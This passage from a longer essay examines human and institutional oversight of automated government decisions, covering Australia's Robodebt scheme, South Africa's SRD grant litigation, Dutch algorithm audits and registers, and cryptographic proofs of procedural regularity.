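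In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the officer had not gone through that process. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change as agencies change how they make decisions.

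The majority's view could also harm people who receive an automated refusal. Australia's main federal statute on judicial review applies mainly to "decisions", so the less an official thinks about a case, the harder it may be to challenge the result under that statute. People can still reach a court in other ways. Under EU law, by contrast, Article 22 gives people more protection when no human was involved.

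### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 Australia ran a debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the income in their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for a longer period. Officials had previously asked employers for the missing details. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to people telling them to explain the difference themselves. If they did not, it spread the income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

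Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so the calculation makes it appear that she hid A$1,000 in every fortnight she was unemployed.

After the agency automated the process in 2016, cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

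A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. By its figures, the government had expected to save almost A$4.8 billion, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

Requiring a caseworker to approve each debt would not have prevented this. Staff calculated debts from averages by hand in the scheme's first phase, and those debts had no better legal basis. A caseworker following the same instructions would have produced the same debts more slowly. The most important change was that officials stopped asking employers for the fortnightly figures, which could have shown that there was no debt.

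From March 2017, members of an independent appeals tribunal ruled that an average could not prove a debt. These rulings were not public, and the department did not appeal against them but continued to use averages for everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could rule on the method. The government conceded in another case that November. An agency can thus delay a ruling on its whole system by giving in to the few people who sue.

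The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions that would require agencies to explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit these systems. The government accepted these proposals at least in principle and consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

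From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require agencies and companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially support, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. Such a statement might have alerted people to Robodebt, but the duty gives nobody a right to a human decision or to an explanation of their own case.

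### South Africa: an appeal without new evidence

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. The grant now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about eight million people. Applicants apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compares their details with government tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population records, and checks every month how much money has entered their bank accounts. If more than R624 has come in, SASSA refuses the grant for that month.

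*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), a High Court judgment, found both checks unreasonable. The parties accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. The bank check ignored why people had received money. If a woman's sister sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, the check would count it as the woman's income.

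An appeal to an independent tribunal should have corrected such mistakes. But applicants had to appeal online, and the rules prohibited any evidence that they had not given SASSA when they applied. The application form had no place for extra information. The woman could not send the tribunal her sister's message or the pharmacy's receipt, so its members had to judge her case from much the same record that the software had used.

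The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is hard to determine. The organisations that sued cited a 2021 estimate that old unemployment data kept out 35% of eligible applicants, about 4.5 million people. That estimate predates the April 2022 rules, which gave the bank check priority over the databases. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when those rules took effect. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so automation cannot explain all of it.

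#### What the High Court ordered

Judge Twala struck down the database and bank checks and ruled that only regular income counts. He also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and removed the ban on new evidence in appeals, which the government had conceded was too strict. He did not change the rule that people must lodge their appeals online.

The judgment rests on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance. South Africa's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling, much as Article 22 does, but the judge needed neither that law nor the software's code to reach his decision. South African courts can require the government to show what research it did for a social policy, which alternatives it considered and why it chose that policy. People affected by an individual decision can request written reasons. If the agency gives none,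 a court presumes that the agency had no good reason unless the agency proves otherwise. Lord Sales suggested a similar presumption for Britain.

The government's best argument is that it has to check income somehow, and without the bank check it would depend mostly on what applicants say about themselves. The organisations had proposed a milder alternative that would have left room for an improved bank check. SASSA would have had six months to report how it would correct the check's faults, and would have disregarded the results until it had done so.

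*Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), announced in October 2026 that banks would begin flagging the accounts of benefit recipients who may have undeclared savings or have stayed abroad too long. The DWP says that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and may lead to further enquiries. In South Africa, by contrast, the bank's figure could determine the outcome without anyone asking the applicant about it.

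#### The government's appeal

The High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, allAfrica reported. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved its judgment. It had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, and SASSA has continued its monthly checks.

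GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the agency's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, told the court that a process requiring human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis". If officials spent five minutes a month on each of the roughly 15 million people in the system, the agency would need 1.25 million hours a month, the work of about 7,800 full-time staff.

Van Eeden is therefore right about a system in which officials check everyone, but the organisations did not ask for one. Their lawyer, Jason Brickhill, explained that the order on applications would only allow in-person applications from the minority who cannot apply online. Officials could also concentrate on contested refusals. If 100,000 people appealed each month and each appeal took half an hour, SASSA would need about 310 staff.

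The government also argued that applicants already have human help. Van Eeden pointed to free call centres that provide "human intervention in the application process", according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026). Help with a form is useful to someone without internet access, but a call is a review only if the person answering can correct a wrong result.

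### Scaling review to the stakes

| | When must a human decide? | What must the human know? | What can a court demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | By default when a significant decision uses sensitive data; otherwise a human steps in on request | Not specified | A candid explanation and proof that the authority looked into bias |
| Canada (federal) | At impact levels III and IV | More at each level | Reasons that reflect the stakes |
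| Australia | Where a statute requires it | No general rule | A legal basis for the decision, and often written reasons |
| South Africa | By default when profiling alone would decide | No general rule | Written reasons and a justification of the policy |

Canada's directive is the only one of these rules that formally rates a system and sets the amount of review accordingly. This makes sense because officials have limited time, and a mistake about a parking permit matters less than one about a deportation. But the directive's success depends on how the government measures the stakes.

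The amount of money at stake is a poor measure of how seriously a decision affects someone. A rejected South African applicant loses only R370 a month, but the grant is for people who may not have enough to eat. Canada's questionnaire is a better measure because it covers effects on people's health and economic interests, and how long those effects last.

A rating can also fail to reflect the number of people affected. The same legal error affected 433,000 people under Robodebt, but the average claim was about A$4,000 and the government could in principle repay it, so a rating based on one claim might have been moderate. One competent lawyer with the power to stop the scheme could have prevented more harm than thousands of caseworkers reviewing individual debts. When a system affects many people, the rating should therefore require a check of the rule itself, even if the stakes of each decision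 are small.

Agencies can keep a tool's rating low by saying that it only helps prepare a decision. The DWP's model only selects claims, and Chinook only displays data, so the stakes look small if the agency rates that step alone. It would be safer to rate the tool by the worst decision it can lead to, such as ending a family's benefit or refusing a visa.

The stakes also depend on whether a system can refuse people or only approve them. Canada's immigration department has a separate system that can find routine visitor visa applicants eligible but cannot refuse anyone. Officers consider the applications it does not approve. This saves work on easy cases and keeps a human involved in every refusal, but officers may still be suspicious of an application because the system did not approve it.

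Even a well-designed scale mostly determines how much review a case gets. The South African tribunal had the power to reverse any refusal that came before it, but its members would have needed to see the pharmacy receipt to use that power well.

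## Checks that do not depend on the caseworker

If the South African tribunal had seen the pharmacy receipt, it could have corrected one woman's refusal, but it would not have learned how many other applicants the bank check was wrong about. Finding that out requires examining the whole system. An elected body could do so before an agency starts using the system. Later, auditors can inspect it, the public can read about it in a register, and mathematical proofs can show which rule the software applied.

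### Approval before use

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that legislators should stop treating such oversight as the main safeguard. He instead proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency first publishes a report justifying the tool. The public or an elected body must then approve the report before the agency may use the tool.

The report has to show that an algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses however accurate the algorithm is, and cites scholars and communities who put facial recognition and predictive policing in this group. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data. The tests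 should be stricter when mistakes do more harm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only humans; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only humans; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

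A program that compares incomes with published limits could move to the bottom left cell of this table once someone has tested it. Houston's teacher scores would have stayed in the top row because the company kept its formula secret.

An agency that wants officials to work with the algorithm must also show that they can oversee it. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find where people misuse the tool, followed by experiments with the officials who will use it. Planted errors could provide part of this evidence. Once the tool is in use, the agency should keep collecting data, for example on whether officials override it more often for one racial group. Green found no policy that required such tests before an agency adopted a tool.

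The order of the two questions matters to Green. A tool with an unjust purpose would still be unjust if reviewers caught every error, and their competence would make it harder for critics to argue against the tool.

For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. Departments must publish reports on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the reports at an open meeting before it votes. State and federal agencies could instead publish a draft and answer public comments, as they already do for new regulations.

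Such procedures can take years. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of an American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing one number took the agency three years, during which it had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. A fraud model that took this long to approve would be out of date before anyone used it.

Green's answer is to require approval only for high-stakes uses. Going by the figures Caputo cites, American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, so about one in eight would need approval. Delay also does less harm than some of the failures it might prevent. Robodebt cost the Australian government more than twice what it saved, so it would have been worth spending a year on a proper legal check.

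A shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Few city councillors can judge whether an error rate is acceptable, and a small agency may have nobody who can measure it. Arguably, an agency that cannot evaluate a tool cannot supervise it either, and should not have it. Cities that buy the same product could share the cost of testing it, but each would still have to test its own reviewers, because how officials respond to an algorithm depends on local working conditions.

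Elected bodies may also approve a harmful tool because the people it targets are unpopular, as those suspected of benefit fraud usually are. Bans would help, but politicians decide what to ban. Green says that 62 European organisations asked for bans before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, but the proposal did not ban most of the uses they named and only labelled them "high-risk". He takes this as a reason to give the public real power to refuse. It is also a reason to keep courts involved, since votes protect minorities poorly. Green describes the Cambridge procedure but does not say how often the council has rejected anything, so it is unclear how much difference requiring approval makes.

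### Auditors with access

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines how the government spends money and carries out policy. It can question officials and read internal documents that a claimant would never see. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presents the framework the court developed for examining government algorithms, and *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applies it to nine systems in use. The auditors asked who was responsible for each system, whether anyone checked it for bias, how the agency protected personal data and who could change the software. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

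| Result | What the algorithms did |
|---|---|
| Met the requirements | Assessed medical fitness to drive; matched traffic fines to addresses; sent municipalities signals about welfare payments |
| Failed mainly on IT security | Assessed claims for housing benefit, state pensions and Covid aid to businesses |
| Failed on several points | Judged passport photos; searched for earlier records of migrants; forecast where crime would occur |

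The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), shows what auditors can find out that a caseworker can't. The agency responsible for identity documents had hired a company to develop and run the program that assesses passport photos. The contract had no clear terms about the algorithm, so the agency could not check whether the program still worked properly. If the program rejected the photos of one ethnic group too often, neither the clerks nor the agency could tell.

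In the Covid aid scheme, software approved low-risk applications without any official, and businesses had their money within five days. Officials examined the high-risk ones, with advice from the software on what to check, and only an official could refuse an application. But the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it granted. The auditors wrote that this made it unclear whether the agency had approved and refused the right applications.

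The auditors also reported that when the benefits agency shut down its discriminatory risk model in 2020, it lost a way to direct its limited staff to the applications most likely to contain errors, and needed more people to do the checks. A complete comparison of working with and without the model would include the families it wrongly singled out.

The Court of Audit selected systems it considered risky, so its finding that six out of nine failed can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms. Passing doesn't show that a system's decisions are correct, because the framework mostly tests whether an agency has taken precautions, and an agency can take many without measuring its error rate.

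In the latest round, published in May 2026 as *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the auditors tested a police system called iTrechter against 48 risks. Cameras read the number plates of passing cars, and the software compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. Officers use their own experience to decide which hits to follow up, and a hit alone does not entitle them to use police powers. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, which expires after a year at most. The auditors found that the police fully or partly controlled most of the risks.

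However, for the profiles the auditors examined, the police did not record what happened to the hits, so nobody could say how many officers had followed up or how many of those had produced results. The police had also skipped a privacy assessment that the law requires. When members of parliament asked for details, the auditors replied in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data.

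So a system can do well on most points of a serious audit even though nobody knows whether it works. To find out, the auditors would have to follow a random sample of hits to their outcomes, which is slower than reading documents and interviewing staff. They could also require the police to keep the records, then return a year later to check them.

Audits also cover few systems. The Court of Audit surveyed 70 organisations for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* and counted 433 AI systems that were in use or had been tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. The auditors examine three algorithms a year, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that pace, auditing the 120 AI systems in regular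 use would take 40 years. Choosing the riskiest systems makes better use of the auditors' time, but they need to know which systems exist.

### What a register entry can hide

Public algorithm registers are meant to provide that overview. The Dutch government runs a national one, and some cities keep their own. DutchNews reports that only 5% of the AI systems in the 2024 count were in the official register. A register costs much less than an audit and anyone can read it, but agencies write their own entries.

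*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one entry in the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The entry describes Avola, a program that turns the rules on welfare benefits into questions and conclusions for caseworkers. The researchers asked eight people to reconstruct how the city controls the program. Four worked for the city, two for municipal ombudsmen and two for civil society organisations, though not all took part in every stage.

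The entry stresses that Avola makes no decisions and that a caseworker always has the final say. De Troya and colleagues call the caseworker's discretion "a comforting but shaky reassurance". One participant pointed out that the entry does not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might, for instance, be short of time, or have to justify every departure from Avola's advice in writing to colleagues who check whether it was warranted.

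The entry was just as brief about risk. It gave only "Yes" for assessments of data protection and fundamental rights, with no details of who had done them or what they had found. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence of violations. But the answer on the form about how the city measured Avola's errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A city employee told the researchers that the municipality lacked the expertise or resources for a thorough assessment.

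Even a small error rate can be estimated. If specialists had redone 300 random cases without finding an error, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Without such a test, neither the city nor readers of its register can tell a very good system from one whose errors nobody has looked for.

No caseworkers took part in the study, and it has no data on what they do with Avola. The researchers constructed scenarios in which review could fail, for example because a caseworker trusts a result based on outdated records. They therefore showed that the entry provides no evidence for its reassurance, which may still be true.

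A register can be useful even if few citizens read it. De Troya and colleagues cite research which found that filling in the forms makes agencies review their systems and consider the risks. The entries could also serve journalists, ombudsmen and campaigners better than they do now. For a system with a human reviewer, the word "Yes" is less useful to them than a few figures would be: the time per case, the override rate, and the share of known errors that reviewers caught in a test.

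### Proving which rule the software applied

Even if a register included the complete source code, reading it would not prove that the agency used it to produce a particular result, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms*. Civio can look for mistakes in BOSCO's code, but cannot tell from the code alone whether the ministry ran the same version on the day it refused someone. Ordinary log files don't prove this either, because anyone with access can rewrite them.

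Kroll and colleagues propose building systems so that the agency can prove what it did, even if the rule stays secret. Suppose an agency uses this rule to decide which housing benefit claims to check:

- 2 points if the declared income is more than €1,000 below the income in the tax records;
- 1 point if the claimant changed bank accounts in the past 90 days;
- check the claim if it has 3 points.

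The agency wants to keep the rule secret so that fraudsters cannot stay just under the limits. It could proceed as follows.

1. Before any claims arrive, the agency combines the rule, R, with a long random number, k, and puts them through a hash function, H. This is a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, like a fingerprint. The agency publishes the fingerprint C = H(R, k). This is called a *commitment*. Nobody can work back from C to the rule, and the agency cannot find a different rule with the same fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely rules and testing whether the fingerprints match.
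2. A woman declares an income of €18,000. The tax records show €19,500, and she changed banks 40 days ago. The agency makes a second fingerprint, D = H(x, r), from her data, x, and another random number, r. It gives her x and r, so that she can see which data it used and check them against D.
3. The software applies the rule. She has 3 points, so the result, y, is "check".
4. The agency issues a *zero-knowledge proof*. This shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is: "We know a rule and data that match the fingerprints C and D, and this rule applied to these data gives the result y."
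5. Anyone can run a program that tests the proof against C, D and y. The woman does not learn the rule, but she learns that the agency fixed it before she applied and used it in her case.

An agency can prove that a calculation is correct without revealing it. In one simple kind of proof, the agency splits the calculation into pieces and disguises each with random numbers. The checker then asks to see some pieces, chosen at random. Each request reveals only numbers that look random, but if the agency has cheated, there is a good chance that the pieces will be inconsistent. If a cheating agency had an even chance of passing each request, it would pass 40 in a row less than once in a trillion attempts. Modern proofs compress the exchange into a single file that people can check later.

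Across many cases, these proofs form a record that the agency cannot secretly change. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, which describes the same method, calls this record an audit log that the public can verify. The log could show that the agency used one policy for everybody. A court that later ordered the agency to hand over the rule could compare it with C to be sure it had the right version.

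The method can also protect random checks. Kroll and colleagues warn that an official could rerun a computer's draw until it picked the person he wanted, and the result would look as random as any other. To prevent this, the agency can commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with one it doesn't control, such as the result of a later public lottery.

#### A consistent rule can still be unlawful

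These proofs show that the government fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. They do not show that the rule is fair or legal. If Australia had used them for Robodebt, each debt calculated from averaged income could have come with a valid proof that the government had applied its unlawful formula correctly.

| Problem | Would the proof expose it? |
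|---|---|
| The agency changed the rule after seeing the claimant | Yes |
| It applied a harsher rule to one person | Yes |
| A register contains the wrong income | Only if she notices it in her data |
| The rule contradicts the statute | No |
| A neutral factor disadvantages a minority | No |
| A caseworker approved the result without reading it | No |

An agency could also prove some facts without publishing the rule, such as that the software never receives a claimant's nationality. In the Dutch childcare case, that would have ruled out the most obvious discrimination, but not the effect of the age of people's citizen service numbers, which did not look like a sign of origin.

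Kroll and colleagues also discuss software verification, which can help with legality. Specialists use logic to prove that a program has a property for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. For example, they could prove that a discount's income limit rises by €3,000 with *each* child, and would discover a program that stopped counting after two. Airbus has used such methods for aircraft software. The methods are expensive, and someone must first turn the statute into precise statements, which is feasible for an income limit but much less so for a word like "hardship".

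Zero-knowledge proofs work best for small models. A points system, decision tree or logistic regression uses a limited number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, and a proof can cover them all with a reasonable amount of computation. Neural networks are harder because a single output may require billions of operations. By 2024 cryptographers could produce proofs for language models with billions of parameters, but proving one answer took minutes on powerful hardware, far longer than producing the answer. If the model belongs to an outside company, that company would also have to cooperate.

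This limit matters less for benefits than it might seem, because many of the models that score claimants are small. The greater obstacle is that an agency has to design its system for such proofs from the beginning. Even then, a proof that the agency ran a language model correctly would not show that the model's answer was right.

### A "scrutable state"

Caputo proposes changes to American administrative law that would bring these kinds of evidence before a court. He argues that agencies need expertise to deal with complex technology, but that courts, Congress and the public become less able to understand agencies' work as it grows more complex. In response, the law has come to require more records and reasons, which have themselves become hard to follow. In Caputo's account, the Supreme Court has recently tried to restore accountability by moving power from expert agencies to judges, Congress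 and the president, but this makes government less capable. He would rather make agencies "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand what an agency did and who was responsible.

He suggests three new rules for the AI that agencies use:

- a "Model and System Dossier", which adds to the official record what each system is for, how the agency tested and monitors it, and which version it used;
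- a "material-model-change trigger", which defines when an update amounts to changing the rule that the system applies, so that the agency must follow a formal procedure;
- "deference to audit", under which judges would check whether the agency had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would no longer defer to its expertise as such.

The dossier would help a judge in a case like the humanities grants case, where the government's first 27 documents did not mention ChatGPT. The trigger resembles Talbert's proposal for disability examiners' software, but it concerns changes to AI models.

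Deferring to audits also addresses the complaint about delay, because an agency can use one evaluation of a system in many cases. If an audit takes 2,000 hours and the system makes 500,000 decisions, the audit averages about 14 seconds per decision, which is too little time for a caseworker to do a meaningful review.

But the rule would make the quality of the audit decisive. If a judge deferred to an audit like iTrechter's, the police could win even though nobody had recorded what happened to their hits. The standards would have to include error rates measured on real cases, and the auditor would have to be independent of the agency and its supplier. Claimants would also need to keep the right to challenge the decisions made about them, because a system that passes its audit will still get some cases wrong.

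Caputo expects AI to help the overseers too, by letting judges, legislators and the public ask questions about huge records at low cost. This could have helped with the thousands of documents the government eventually produced in the grants case, but it would not have revealed what was missing at first.

A dossier that covers monitoring should describe how the officials are monitored as well as the model. If an official has approved 2,000 outputs in a row from a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, a supervisor should find out whether the official lacks time, information or authority before blaming anyone. Such figures would also make it harder for an agency to tell a court that a human had reviewed every case.

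An agency can write a complete dossier only if it has the information, which the Dutch passport-photo agency did not. Agencies could get that information by negotiating better contracts, or by developing their most important systems themselves and owning the code. An agency that developed its own system could no longer cite a supplier's trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. But it would need to employ specialists, at a time when, as Caputo notes, the American government is reducing its expert workforce. An agency that owns its code may also still keep it secret, as the French agency CNAF fought to do in court.
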